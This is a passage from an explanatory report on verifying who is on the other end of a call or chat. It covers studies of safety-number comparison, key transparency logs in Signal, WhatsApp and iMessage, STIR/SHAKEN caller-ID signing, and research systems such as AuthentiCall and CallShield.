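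The length of the code matters too. In *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability*, Turner, Shahandashti and Petrie (2023) asked 162 people to each compare 20 pairs of codes on two simulated phones. Twelve pairs matched and four were completely different. The other four differed only in one group of five digits just past the middle, where earlier research suggested that people pay less attention.

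| Length of code | Near matches accepted | Matching codes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 digits | 13.2% | 0.9% |
| 40 digits | 30.9% | 2.7% |
| 60 digits | 43.5% | 2.0% |

Signal and WhatsApp use 60-digit codes. When participants compared codes of that length, 39% caught all four near matches and 31% missed all four, so some people apparently read the whole code while others only glanced at it.

These participants saw both codes side by side, yet they did far worse than those in Shirvanian's study. That may be partly because they worked online for $2, without supervision, while Shirvanian's participants sat next to a researcher and were warned about the risks. Turner and colleagues also excluded 22 people who got at least one of the completely different pairs wrong, judging that they were not paying attention. Many real users don't pay attention either, so these exclusions probably make the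 results look better than everyday practice.

Turner and colleagues conclude that the codes in Signal and WhatsApp give considerably less security than people usually assume. But to create a near match for a 60-digit code, an attacker would have to keep generating keys until one produced almost the right digits. The apps slow this search by repeating the hash 5,200 times for each key, which brings the total to about 2⁹⁵ hash computations. At a trillion a second, that would take more than a billion years. The 43.5% is therefore a good measure of how carefully people read, but it isn't the success rate of an attack that an ordinary criminal could carry out.

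Words are easier to compare than digits. *Performance and Usability of Visual and Verbal Verification of Word-based Key Fingerprints* (Livsey, Petrie and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 62 people compared five-word codes by reading them and by listening to a recording. The false codes shared three of their five words with the genuine ones, yet the typical participant caught them all. Listening caused more false alarms than reading, probably because people misheard unusual words. Of the participants, 94% used a secure messaging app, but 82% had never compared a code before.

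### Confirming a profile instead of a code

Because people dislike codes, some researchers have tried to replace them with something more familiar. In *I Don't Even Have to Bother Them!*, Vaziripour, Howard and colleagues (2019) added social media accounts to Signal's check. The app shows profiles that are supposed to be the friend's, and the user confirms that they are. The app then checks that the key posted on those accounts matches the key from Signal's server. The 42 participants found this convenient but barely inspected the accounts. Häring and colleagues (2024) point out that the study never subjected participants to an attack.

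In *Stress Testing Social Media Authentication Ceremonies of End-to-End Encrypted Messaging*, Alatawi, Rahaman and Saxena (2026) simulated an attack in which a dishonest server presented fake accounts that had the friend's name and picture and displayed a false key. The thirty participants, most of whom described themselves as proficient in security, accepted the genuine profiles in 96% of cases and the fakes in 93%, but profiles of unrelated people in only 2%. They spent as long on the fakes as on the genuine profiles, about 31 seconds each, and none reported being suspicious of the fakes. The attack usually worked even on people who opened every linked account.

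The 93% figure is weak evidence of how careful these people were. The researchers had created both the "genuine" and the fake accounts and made them match in everything the app displayed, so participants had almost no way to tell them apart. Alatawi and colleagues conclude that when the server may be dishonest, a check can work only if the screen includes something the attacker cannot copy, or something the user can compare with what they already know. For example, if Ben has followed Anna's real account for years, he could open it himself and look for the key there, rather than rely on a link from the server he is trying to check.

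### Noticing that a mark is missing

Noticing that a security mark is missing is harder than comparing codes, because there is nothing to look at. Yet a missing mark is often the only clue, since an impostor who cannot forge the mark will leave it out. The best evidence on this comes from web browsers, which for years showed a padlock on encrypted pages. Users were supposed to be wary when it was absent.

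In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Stuart Schechter and colleagues had 67 bank customers log in to a bank's website several times while the researchers removed one sign of safety after another. When the signs of an encrypted connection disappeared, nobody withheld their password. The researchers then removed a picture that each customer had chosen earlier to help them recognise the bank's real site. Of the 25 people using their own accounts, 23 still entered their passwords. The picture served much the same purpose as a caller's photograph on the screen during a call.

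Browsers later moved away from a more prominent mark, a company's name displayed next to its web address. To get it, a company had to buy a special certificate, whose issuer checked the company's legal identity. In a large field experiment for *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019), Christopher Thompson and colleagues stopped showing the name to some Chrome users. Most measures of those users' behaviour did not change. That year, Chrome and Firefox moved the name from the address bar to a panel that people have to open.

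Since 2018, Chrome has labelled unencrypted pages "Not secure", so people see a warning instead of having to notice that a padlock is missing. This became practical only after most websites had adopted encryption. Before then, the label would have appeared on most sites and people would have learned to ignore it.

Phone companies face the same choice when they label callers as verified. In *Are You Going to Answer That?* (2020), Imani Sherman and colleagues studied labels and warnings from apps that block automated calls. The most effective ones made people up to 43% less likely to answer an unwanted call. But an attacker could cancel out that benefit with a little information about the target, such as a phone number they knew. This suggests that a familiar name or number can outweigh a label, though the study measured whether people would answer, which is a much smaller decision than whether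 to send money.

A call from a spoofed number can be hard to recognise. Suppose Ben's phone puts a tick next to Anna's name when it has verified her. If an impostor forges her number, her name appears without the tick, and Ben has to notice the missing tick on a screen that otherwise looks almost the same. A call from an unknown account is easier to recognise, unless the caller has copied Anna's name and photograph. Even if Ben notices the unknown account, he might believe the caller's explanation for using it.

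### Why the checks fail

Most people do not know about the attack that the codes are meant to reveal. When Vaziripour and colleagues asked the pairs of friends who else might be able to read their messages, they mentioned the app's developer, people with access to the phone, hackers and governments. Nobody described an attacker who sits between two callers and passes on what they say. Someone who has never heard of this attack sees a video call with a friend as complete proof, and sees no point in reading out dozens of digits afterwards.

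People also misunderstand what the app shows them. Some participants thought WhatsApp's tick marks, which mean that a message has arrived, meant that it was secure. In a trial run before the Vienna experiment, Schröder and colleagues asked six people from their own research groups to "verify" the other person. None of them managed to compare keys, because each understood the word differently. People do much better with a familiar idea, such as a shared secret. In an earlier test of the messaging app ChatSecure, described by Vaziripour and colleagues, 20% of 20 participants succeeded in comparing a fingerprint, 30% with a QR code and 85% with a shared secret.

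Hidden controls are easier to fix than either of these problems. WhatsApp and Messenger kept the codes in menus and left people to work out how to exchange them. Viber started a call between the two friends and showed the code during it. Of the 24 pairs with slides, 23 completed the check on Viber, compared with only 15 on Messenger.

Good design does less to reduce the effort, because Ben has to repeat the check for each contact. At 11 minutes each, 30 contacts would take five and a half hours. He would get faster with practice, and Herzberg and Leibowitz measured an average of only about 70 seconds for the check. But the codes are tedious. One participant looked at Viber's 48 digits and exclaimed, "It's about eight years long!" Each contact also has to be willing to take part.

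Even people who check a contact's key have to check it again when the contact reinstalls the app or gets a new phone, because the key changes. Someone with 60 contacts who each replace their phone every three years would receive about 20 warnings a year. Nearly all of these would be harmless, because real attacks are rare. Yadav and colleagues warn that people who have to confirm every change will probably tire of it and start to ignore the warnings.

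### From managing keys to answering a call

Most of the problems with encrypted email cannot occur on a call. PGP users had to handle keys correctly just to send a secret message, and many failed at that before an attacker was even a concern. Ben only needs to know whether the caller's key matches the one his phone has stored for Anna, and the phone can check this instantly. The check is useful even if he never compares codes with her, as long as the first key was genuine.

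There is a strong case that automation has already solved the main problem. Billions of people now send encrypted messages without knowing what a key is, a scale PGP never came close to reaching. Scanning a QR code almost eliminated mistakes in the comparison test, and Signal can check some contacts' keys without involving the user. People seem happy to let software do the work. In a study of email that Vaziripour and colleagues summarise, participants understood that exchanging keys by hand was more secure, but preferred a central server that did it for them and considered its security good enough.

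The opposing argument is that automation only moves the difficulty to the moment when the phone gives a warning. This happened in Vienna, where Signal detected the false key for all 28 students and most of them then made the wrong decision about it. In Shirvanian's QR test, a participant once reported that two codes matched after the app had displayed that they did not. Better software may make this worse in one respect. If false warnings become rare, Ben will have had no practice when he gets a real one, and Anna's voice may be on the line explaining that she has a new phone. None of the code-comparison studies included an attacker who talked people out of a warning.

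Both arguments are partly right, and which one matters more depends on what the phone asks Ben to do. "Anna's key has changed. Accept?" is a poor question because Ben can't know why the key changed, and the easiest answer lets an attacker impersonate Anna. The phone could instead hide Anna's name and photograph on any call that fails the check, and offer a button that calls her on another number he has saved. Ben could use this without understanding keys. Hiding the name would annoy people whenever a friend bought a new phone, so they would also need an easy way to restore it, such as scanning a code the next time they met.

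No such design can help when the call comes from an unknown account, because Ben still has to decide for himself to check. Garfinkel and Miller's participants did worst against the same kind of attack in 2005. Parents hardly appear in this research, so it is hard to predict how they would do. Everyone in the 2017 study of friends was between 18 and 34, and nobody in Turner's study gave an age above 60.

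## Public logs that check keys automatically

On Signal and WhatsApp, Ben's app gets Anna's public key from the company's server, both at first contact and whenever she changes phones. If the server sends Mallory's key instead, Ben's app will identify Mallory as Anna, and Mallory can relay their calls or call Ben as Anna. An intruder on the server could swap the keys. The company could also do it by choice, and *One Protocol to Rule Them All?* (2023) points out that it could come under legal pressure to do so.

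Comparing codes would expose the false key, but few people do it. Meta (2023) calculates that a group of 100 has 4,950 pairs to compare. Key transparency automates most of this work. The company keeps a public, append-only log of which key belongs to which account, and apps and outside auditors check that everyone sees the same key for each account.

### A tree with four accounts

*CONIKS* (Melara, Blankstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an early system of this kind for ordinary users' keys. The system proves that Ben receives the same key for an account in Anna's name as everyone else, including Anna. Her phone created the key, so it can recognise a false one, and Ben benefits from its check without having to contact her. The system does not prove that the account really belongs to a person called Anna, which the researchers considered impractical for software to do.

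The server arranges all accounts and keys in a tree. It hashes each account's name and key together, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains.

Take a service with four users and a toy hash that multiplies the left number by 3 and the right number by 7, adds the results and keeps the last two digits. The last column shows what happens if the server lists Mallory's key under Anna's name:

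| | True tree | Tree with Mallory's key |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 41 | 63 |
| Carla | 17 | 17 |
| Ben | 58 | 58 |
| David | 26 | 26 |
| Anna and Carla combined | 42 | 8 |
| Ben and David combined | 56 | 56 |
| Root | 18 | 16 |

In the true tree, for example, Anna's and Carla's numbers give 3 × 41 + 7 × 17 = 242, which the hash shortens to 42.

The company signs the root, 18, and sends it to every app. When Ben's app asks for Anna's key, the server also sends the numbers 17 and 56 as proof that the key is in the tree. The app hashes Anna's name and key to get 41, combines that with 17 to get 42, and combines 42 with 56 to get 18, which matches the signed root. If the server sent Mallory's key with the same proof, the app would get 16 and reject the key. With numbers this small, the server could get Mallory's key accepted by sending 42 instead of 56, which brings the result back to 18. CONIKS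 uses 256-bit hashes, which make finding such a substitute impractical.

Doubling the number of accounts adds one number to the proof, so a proof for a billion accounts contains about 30 numbers, or roughly a kilobyte. Melara and colleagues estimated that an app would download 17.6 kilobytes a day to monitor its own entry among about four billion accounts, with hourly updates. The real tree also hides who uses the service. The server computes each account's position with a secret key and mixes a random number into each entry, so Ben cannot tell from the 17 that Carla has an account.

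### How a dishonest server could still cheat

If Mallory controls the server, she can publish the tree with the root 16, and Ben's app will accept her key. But Anna's app regularly looks up its own entry, so it will find a key it did not create and alert Anna. If it checked only occasionally, Mallory could insert her key for ten minutes and restore the real one before the next check. CONIKS therefore has the app check every update, including those it missed while the phone was off.

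Mallory could also sign both roots, showing 18 to Anna and 16 to Ben. Each phone's own check would succeed. To make this attack, called a split view, hard to hide, each signed root includes a hash of the previous one, and apps reject a root that does not continue the series they have seen. Once Mallory has split the tree, she has to maintain both versions forever. If anyone compares the two roots, the company's signature on both proves that it cheated.

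These checks detect an attack after it has begun. They cannot stop a company from replacing Anna's key, because people lose phones and need a way to register new keys. By default, CONIKS lets the company accept a new key without a signature from the old one. The company could fake a request for a new key, and only Anna would know that she had not made it. Melara and colleagues also proposed a strict setting in which the old key must sign its replacement, but someone who chose it and then lost her only phone would permanently lose her account name.

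### Who compares the roots

Exposing a split view requires comparing roots through a channel that Mallory does not control. *Key Transparency Architecture* (McMillion, 2026), a draft for the internet standards body IETF, describes several ways to do this. Outside auditors can sign the roots they have seen. An app can request the root anonymously, so that the server cannot choose a version based on which user is asking. Users can also swap roots directly, for instance by scanning a QR code, but this works only if the swaps eventually connect everyone.

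Auditors check that each update has only one root and that each new version of the log preserves the old one. Apps can also check the history without downloading the whole log. *Key Transparency Protocol* (McMillion and Linker, 2026), a draft from the same group, illustrates this with a log that grows from five entries to seven. The app has kept two numbers from the old log, one covering the first four entries and one for the fifth. The server sends the numbers for the sixth and seventh, and the app combines all four to compute the new root. If the company had altered an old entry, the result would not match.

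An auditor cannot tell whether a key is genuine. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that audits WhatsApp's log, sees only hashes, according to Meunier and Galicer in *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*. If Mallory openly adds her key to the log, the auditor will approve the update just as it would if Anna had bought a new phone, so Anna's own app has to detect the attack.

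*Think Global, Act Local* (2020) objects that users have to trust auditors because they can't check the auditors' work. Yadav and colleagues proposed that users' apps do the auditing. But *Fortress* (Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh, 2026) points out that this would expose a split view only if people on either side of it happened to make a secure connection, and that users could not know whether they were in a protected part of the network.

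In Kucherenko's design, a user's contacts, and their contacts, vouch for the user's key. A user who loses her phone and all her keys has to reach one contact outside the service, for example by meeting a friend and scanning a code. Otherwise a dishonest server could give her false keys for all her friends and give them a false key for her. Kucherenko and colleagues argue that a system without auditors or another outside reference needs this step at least once after each loss. Their design is not ready for use, partly because it assumes that every user is online for every update.

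### WhatsApp, iMessage and Messenger

A design like CONIKS took eight years to reach one of the largest messaging apps. One obstacle was that storage in CONIKS grows with every update of the tree, even for accounts whose keys have not changed. Later designs removed that overhead.

WhatsApp's log, announced in April 2023, has to record tens of thousands of key changes a minute. The server collects the changes and updates the tree every five minutes (WhatsApp, 2023). When Ben opens Anna's contact details or the encryption page, his app checks her key and his own current key. The check also covers WhatsApp calls, which rely on the same keys. In August 2023, the app could not yet review the history of its own keys, so an attacker who restored the real key quickly had a better chance of going unnoticed. WhatsApp planned to add that review. The company publishes the audit records for anyone to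 check, and Cloudflare began auditing them in 2024.

Apple described the design of its Contact Key Verification for iMessage in October 2023, when the feature was available in test versions of its software. People have to turn it on, but the checks are then automatic. Apple's *Advancing iMessage security* explains that if Anna and Ben have both enabled it, Ben's phone checks Anna's key when he messages her and shows a warning in the conversation if the check fails, so he doesn't have to notice a missing mark. Apple's devices also verify the log's history themselves and include its hashes in a small share of encrypted messages, so that phones can discover a split view by comparing them. The log received more than two billion entries a week. At launch, Apple audited it internally and promised to share plans for public auditing in 2024.

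Messenger followed in November 2025, with Cloudflare as auditor. Meta records a separate key for each device on which someone has logged in, so the server adds hundreds of thousands of keys to the log about every two minutes. Users can check the keys of their contacts in one-on-one chats.

These companies built their logs to counter an attack that may be very rare. In 2023, 9to5Mac described the threat Apple's feature addresses as one not yet seen in the wild. That is weak evidence of safety, because a successful attack is hard to notice without such a log.

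### How Signal finds a key

Signal launched its version, automatic key verification, in August 2026. In *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*, Yen (2026) compares the log to a ledger that gains a page with every change, where each page comes with an updated index of everyone who has appeared so far.

Suppose the ledger has 100 pages and Anna's only entry is on page 37. The search starts at page 50, whose index contains her name, so her entry is on that page or an earlier one. The index for page 25 does not contain her name, so her entry must be on a later page. After the search checks pages 37, 31, 34 and 36, only page 37 can hold the entry. Each step halves the range, so searching a billion pages takes only about 30 lookups. If Anna has changed her key, the search needs more data than names, but it works on the same principle.

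Signal's server searches the log and returns the data from each page it visits so that Ben's app can verify the result. Anna's app follows the same route when it checks her entry, so it inspects the pages that Ben's app relies on, and neither phone has to read the rest.

Three auditors sign the log, according to Trail of Bits, a security company that runs one of them. Cloudflare and Signal run the other two. Trail of Bits wrote its auditing software from scratch, so a mistake in Signal's code would not automatically affect it. Ben's app requires all three signatures, and each auditor promises to sign only one version of the log. To maintain a split view, Mallory would have to get all three to sign both versions.

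Those signatures can be up to seven days old. McMillion explains that auditors normally work in the background because waiting for them would slow down every update. As a result, a fully malicious server could show Ben a false version for up to a week before his app warned him. That may be acceptable to someone worried about years of surveillance, but it is much too slow to stop a bank transfer during a call.

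### Why Ben still has to tap

Anna's Signal app checks her own entry automatically. To check her key, Ben has to open her profile, choose "View Safety Number" and tap "Verify automatically". If the check succeeds, he sees a green tick and the words "Encryption verified".

When Ben taps, his app compares the key on his phone with the one in the log. If Mallory sends a false key directly to his phone without changing the log, Anna's app will find nothing wrong, and Ben's app won't discover the mismatch until he taps. The risk that a target will tap should discourage her from attacking thousands of people at once, but it protects Ben less if she targets only him and he has never heard of the feature.

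Yen does not explain why Signal left this step to users, but one likely reason is that an automatic check would often fail when nothing was wrong. Signal looks up contacts by phone number but hides people's numbers by default, so Ben cannot check someone he knows only by username. If Anna has changed her number and he still has the old one, his app cannot distinguish that from tampering. If the app warned people automatically in such cases, they would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

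Apple's approach seems better for people who will not look for a button, if both parties have turned the feature on. Signal could come closer to this by automatically checking contacts whose numbers it already has and showing nothing for the others.

### Scanning codes and asking mutual contacts

Google's Key Verifier for Android relies on two people meeting. *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2025* (Kleidermacher, 2025) presented it as protection against scammers who impersonate someone the user knows. Key Verifier stores contacts' public keys on the phone, where several encrypted apps can use them. After Anna and Ben scan QR codes on each other's phones, an app on Ben's phone can show that Anna's key is verified. If someone takes over her number and registers it on another device, her status changes to "no longer verified".

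Ben can tell that a key is Anna's because he sees her while scanning her code, and no log can confirm that for him. But Google's *Android System Key Verifier* lists many harmless reasons for a key to lapse, including a new phone, a new SIM card and simple expiry, and the pair has to scan again after each one. The feature works in Google's Messages and Contacts apps, but not between Android and iPhone. Google also lets people scan a screenshot of a code, which would defeat the purpose if the screenshot arrived through the conversation they were trying to check.

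Google invites other developers to use the same store of keys and advises them to show a prominent warning when a verified key changes. A calling app could use the store to display Anna's verification status when she calls, so Ben would not have to verify her separately in each app.

Song and Kwon (2026), in *DKVE*, propose asking mutual contacts. If Ben's app has just received a key for Anna, it can ask whether his cousin Carla's phone has the same one. A plain question would reveal to Carla whom Ben was checking, so the phones proceed more carefully:

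1. The two phones scramble Anna's username with a secret number from Carla's phone. Ben's phone gets the scrambled name but not the secret, and Carla's phone does not learn which name it was.
2. Carla's phone scrambles the names of all her contacts in the same way and packs their keys into a coded table.
3. Ben's phone looks up Anna's scrambled name in the table and compares the key. A name that is not among Carla's contacts yields only random data.

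Carla does learn that Ben has her as a contact, and Ben learns whether she knows Anna. His phone repeats the procedure with other contacts until it has enough evidence. In the main simulations, Song and Kwon assumed that 5% of contacts might give false answers. Each match then counts 19 to 1 in favour of the server's key, since 95% is 19 times 5%. The phone needs about 100 to 1 to accept the key, so two matches are enough, at 361 to 1. It needs 990 to 1 to raise an alarm, which takes three mismatches if there are no matches.

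In simulations on friendship data from Facebook and the Russian network VKontakte, this method detected about 97% of false keys. It did much worse on data from Pokec, a Slovak network where people have few mutual contacts. According to the paper's results table, the check was inconclusive there in 52% of cases with an honest server and 63% with a cheating one, although the paper's text gives 52% as the success rate.

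A close family resembles the first two networks more than Pokec, so the method might suit Ben. But the simulated server gave false keys at random, in 1% of requests. If a real server gave Anna's whole family the same false key after she bought a new phone, comparing their phones would show no mismatch. Anna's own app could still find the false key in a log. Song and Kwon intend their method to supplement logs, and it could make them cheaper to run by answering most queries. The method took about 39 seconds per key in their test, which is acceptable in the background but too long when a phone is already ringing.

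### The five kinds of call

A log shows that everyone sees the same key for an account, but in Yen's words, it "does not verify the identity" of the person behind that account. Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?* also says that the feature does not prevent impersonation or account compromise.

The green tick can therefore appear for an impostor. Suppose he calls Ben from a new Signal account, using Anna's name and photograph. Ben can open the check from his call log. If his app has the account's phone number, the check will succeed, because the public log lists the correct key for the impostor's account. A father who has read that Signal can now verify people could easily take the tick as proof that he was speaking to his daughter.

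When an impostor spoofs Anna's number on the ordinary telephone network, there is no key to look up. A thief who uses her unlocked phone has her usual key, which matches the log. If he registers her account on another phone, the log records a new key just as it would if Anna had bought a new phone, and Ben has to find out another way who made the change.

In a video meeting that people join through a link, Ben usually has no logged account for the other guests. Even if the meeting service kept a log, the log would show only which accounts had joined, and a fake finance director could have a valid account.

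The log directly addresses only the man-in-the-middle attack. If Mallory gets between Anna and Ben by making the server hand out false keys, a lookup can expose her even if she only relays their real voices. The log would not help if she had instead broken into one of their phones, where she could hear the call before it was encrypted.

### A base for other ways to prove identity

Supporters of key transparency can reply that no single layer has to do everything, and that systems for proving identity need reliable keys. If Ben confirms in person that an account is Anna's, but the server can later swap the account's key unnoticed, his confirmation is worth little. McMillion describes credentials made from a log's answers, which one person can send to another to prove which key belongs to an account. An employer could then link that account to a name it has checked, and relatives could confirm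 in person whose account it is.

In Apple's design, each user has an account key that signs the keys of all their devices. When Anna and Ben compare a short code, they verify each other's account keys, so Anna can add a new phone without another comparison. This removes most of the repeated checks that wear people out. But they still have to make the first comparison in person or over another channel that an impostor cannot use.

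The reply is convincing for calls within one service, but each log covers only its own service's accounts. WhatsApp's log cannot show that a Telegram account belongs to Anna. *One Protocol to Rule Them All?* asks whether connected services would have to trust each other's claims about who owns an account.

For people who already know each other, the log is most useful at first contact and when a key changes, because at other times Ben's phone can compare Anna's key with the one it has stored. If his app reports that her safety number has changed and the automatic check succeeds, the server is unlikely to have given him a false key, and the log should eventually expose it if it has. More likely, either Anna has a new phone or somebody has taken over her account, and Ben should find out which before he sends any money.

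## Proving identity over an ordinary phone call

Safety numbers and key logs protect calls inside an app. When Anna makes an ordinary phone call to Ben, his phone receives a caller ID and the sound of a voice, but no key to compare. Phone companies now try to address this by signing the caller's number. Researchers have also designed systems in which the two phones exchange proof of identity themselves.

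### Why caller ID can be forged

The number on Ben's screen comes from the caller's end. When a call starts, the caller's network sends a set-up message containing a number, and each network along the route passes that number to the next. The call can go through even if the number is false, just as a post office will deliver a letter whatever return address is on the envelope. This worked fairly well when a few large companies ran the telephone system. Today some internet calling services let customers choose the number they display. In the United States, the database in which voice providers must register has more than 11,000 filings, according to *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies.

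Networks cannot simply block every call whose number doesn't match the line, because some callers have legitimate reasons to show a different number. A business may want all its calls to show its main number, and a domestic violence shelter may need to hide its own. The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 therefore forbids false caller ID only when someone uses it to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value.

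Enforcement of that law is limited. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) notes that many illegal robocalls (automated calls with a recorded or artificial voice) come from abroad, and that the people behind them rarely pay their fines. The FCC referred nine cases to the Department of Justice between January 2018 and November 2023, and the department actively tried to collect in two.

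### How phone companies sign a number

STIR/SHAKEN is a set of standards for signing caller ID. US carriers have had to use it on their internet-based networks since June 2021, with some exemptions. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) describes how it works. Suppose Anna calls Ben:

1. Anna's carrier decides how much it knows about her and her right to use the number, and picks one of three attestation levels, A, B or C.
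2. It writes the number, the level and its own name into a short record, signs the record with its private key and attaches it to the set-up message, along with the address of the matching public key.
3. Ben's carrier fetches the public key and checks the signature. It also checks the certificate, which one of 11 approved issuers gave to Anna's carrier.
4. Ben's carrier uses the result to help decide whether to block the call or label it.

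Anna's phone is not involved in this, and the private key belongs to her carrier. TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software, collects monthly figures from hundreds of providers that use its products. The table shows the results from its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026).

| Level | What the signing carrier asserts | Share of calls that arrive with it | Robocalls among them |
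|---|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer, who has a right to use the number | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | It knows the customer, but not whether they may use the number | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | It knows neither, for example because the call came from abroad | 8.0% | 7.8% |

Calls rated A are less likely to be robocalls, but they are so common that they still make up about four in ten of the robocalls in the table. The ten providers with the highest robocall shares gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed.

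The lower levels look much better than they used to. *CallShield*, a paper that proposes a rival method, criticises STIR/SHAKEN by saying that 25% of B-level and 33% of C-level calls are robocalls. Those figures also come from TransNexus, but date from October 2022.

Robocall shares are only a rough guide to spoofing. A fraudster who rents a number has a right to use it, so his carrier can properly give his robocalls an A. An impostor who talks to Ben live in Anna's cloned voice isn't making a robocall, so these figures wouldn't include his call.

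An A-level signature is evidence that the caller has a right to use the number, which a spoofer lacks. It does not identify the person speaking. An impostor calling from an unfamiliar number can have an A-level signature, and so can a thief calling from Anna's stolen phone.

### Where the signature gets lost

In August 2026, 54.8% of the calls in TransNexus' data arrived with a signature, the highest share it has recorded. The three attestation levels add up to only 47.5%, and the published breakdown leaves out the rest. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025) reported an A-level share of 28.2%, which has since grown. These figures cover calls that pass from one provider to another, so a family whose phones all use the same carrier may have a different experience.

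Many signatures disappear in transit. The signed record travels in the set-up message of an internet-based call, and older telephone equipment cannot carry it. If one company in the middle of the route uses such equipment, the record is lost before the call reaches Ben's carrier. TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy* counts eight submissions to the FCC that cite this problem and five that cite undeserved A-level signatures. TransNexus suspects that some companies deliberately route calls through older equipment to remove the signature that would identify them.

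TNS (2025), a company that analyses calls for carriers, found that 84% of traffic between the biggest US providers carried a valid signature in the first half of 2025, compared with 21% of other traffic. TNS also describes how criminals can obtain valid signatures with SIM boxes, devices that hold many SIM cards and turn internet calls into mobile calls. The call then leaves from a genuine mobile number, and the carrier signs it as it would any customer's call.

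A missing A means little to Ben by itself, because about two calls in three arrive without one. His carrier could learn more by recording how Anna's calls usually arrive. If her number has come with an A from the same company for three years, the carrier should warn Ben when a call showing her number arrives with a C from a company that brings in foreign traffic. Anna might trigger that warning herself by calling from abroad on holiday, but that would happen far less often than a missing signature.

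### Stricter rules and verified names

Robocalls are still common after five years of call signing. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) reports a count close to the monthly average for 2025. Congress's Joint Economic Committee cites a total of 52.5 billion for that year. Many of these calls are legal, such as clinic reminders, so the total does not measure fraud. The consumer group PIRG found that 44% of phone companies had fully installed the required system by September 2025, down from 47% a year earlier, CBS News reports. That percentage gives a tiny reseller the same weight as Verizon, which helps explain how it could fall while the share of signed calls rose.

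An FCC commissioner acknowledged in May 2026 that carriers had not followed the framework consistently. That month, the commission proposed defining the three levels in its rules, setting stricter conditions for using them and repealing exemptions. The proposal would also require companies in the middle of a route to sign calls that reach them unsigned from older networks. This would increase the number of signed calls and help investigators trace them, but a company in the middle doesn't know Anna, so Ben could learn little about her from its signature.

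Other measures limit who can get a real number, since someone with a real number has less need to forge one. Mack (2026) reports in *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers* that the FCC barred China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from such access in November 2026. Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones* describes new national security certifications for internet phone companies that want direct access to numbers.

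A proposal from April 2026 would have carriers check their customers' identities more thoroughly. This could make an A more trustworthy, because it depends on what the carrier knows. Liu and Quintin (2026), writing for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, object in *The FCC's Spam Call Proposal Is Just a Data Collection Scheme* that carriers would have to collect a lot of personal information from everyone who wants a phone number, and that the plan would still fail to stop unwanted calls. Their objection is stronger for calls between relatives, since Anna would give up some privacy and Ben still wouldn't learn whether she was the one speaking.

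Businesses may soon be able to prove their name as well as their number. In Open Verifiable Calling, a project of the mobile operators' association GSMA, a vetting company checks an organisation's legal identity and its right to use certain numbers, then issues a signed credential that phone networks can check and display. GSMA's *Restoring Trust in Global Voice*, which presents the view of the vetting company Numeracle, announced a live demonstration for the industry's Barcelona congress in 2026. Kech (2026), in *Who's Behind the Call?*, describes a related credential that could trace a number from the regulator to the carrier, the company and its call centre. These schemes could make it harder to pose as Ben's bank, but they do little for Anna, because she has no company registration to check and a certified name would not show Ben that she is his daughter.

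### A data connection beside the call

If the phones exchange the proof themselves, the carriers between them do not have to cooperate. AuthLoop, an early research design, sends the whole exchange through the voice channel. Each phone runs a modem, a program that turns cryptographic messages into sound and back, much as a fax machine does with documents. Any phone line can carry the sound. But phone codecs are designed for speech and distort other sounds, so the modem can send only a little data at a time.

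*AuthentiCall* (Reaves, Blue and colleagues, 2017) moved the exchange to an internet connection that runs alongside the phone call. Each user first proves to AuthentiCall's server that they control their phone number, and the server issues a certificate that links the number to their public key. When Anna dials, her phone alerts Ben's phone through the server. The two phones then swap certificates, new random numbers and public Diffie–Hellman values, all signed, and confirm that they have computed the same secret. This adds at most 1.4 seconds to the start of the call. Because it can finish before Ben answers, he can ignore a call that shows Anna's number but lacks this proof.

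The voice still travels separately through the telephone network, where Mallory could replace it. Recompression would change an ordinary hash even if nobody had tampered with the call, so AuthentiCall uses a digest that changes only slightly when the sound changes slightly. For each second of speech, the phone produces a table of measurements and compares 64 pairs of blocks from it. Each comparison yields eight bits, one per measure, recording which block has the larger value. Compression shifts the values but usually doesn't change which is larger, so most of the bits stay the same.

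Anna's phone sends these 512 bits over the internet connection, and Ben's phone compares them with a digest of the audio it received. On a call without tampering, 10–20% of the bits differ. When different speech replaces the original, 48% differ on average, close to the 50% expected from two unrelated digests. Reaves and colleagues report that the system detected 99% of tampered audio, with about one false alarm in six years.

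AuthentiCall can detect when Mallory substitutes an account number, which a carrier's signature cannot do. She could still listen, because the speech isn't encrypted. The system is most useful where the internet connection is too slow to carry speech, because with a faster connection Anna and Ben could make the whole call in an encrypted app.

### A proof hidden in the conversation

*CallShield*, published in January 2026, returns to the voice channel but hides the exchange in the callers' own speech. It needs no internet connection or help from phone companies. Anna and Ben must have stored a shared secret on their phones beforehand.

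While Anna talks, her phone divides her speech into 40-millisecond frames and adds to each one a faint watermark that stands for a 0 or a 1, which gives 25 bits a second. The earlier watermarks this method builds on, such as AudioSeal, handled a second or more of sound at a time, which is too much for a live conversation. This method takes about 12 milliseconds to add a bit and 4 to read it.

The phones use these bits for a challenge and response:

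1. Anna's phone sends a short start signal.
2. Ben's phone replies with a challenge of 128 bits, made up of a 64-bit random number and a 64-bit identifier for the session.
3. Anna's phone combines the challenge with the shared secret using HMAC, a keyed form of hashing, and sends back the first 128 bits of the result.
4. Ben's phone does the same calculation. If the results match, it reports success and sends a short finish signal.

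Because the challenge is new on every call and the calculation requires the secret, neither an old recording nor a clone of Anna's voice would pass.

A single wrong bit would spoil the response, and at the watermark strength the researchers chose, Ben's phone reads only about 92% of bits correctly in clean speech, so the phones add redundancy. The simplest method is to send each bit three times and take a majority vote. A 1 is sent as 111 and still counts as 1 if it arrives as 101. *CallShield* uses a more efficient code that expands 128 bits to 511 and can correct up to 55 errors.

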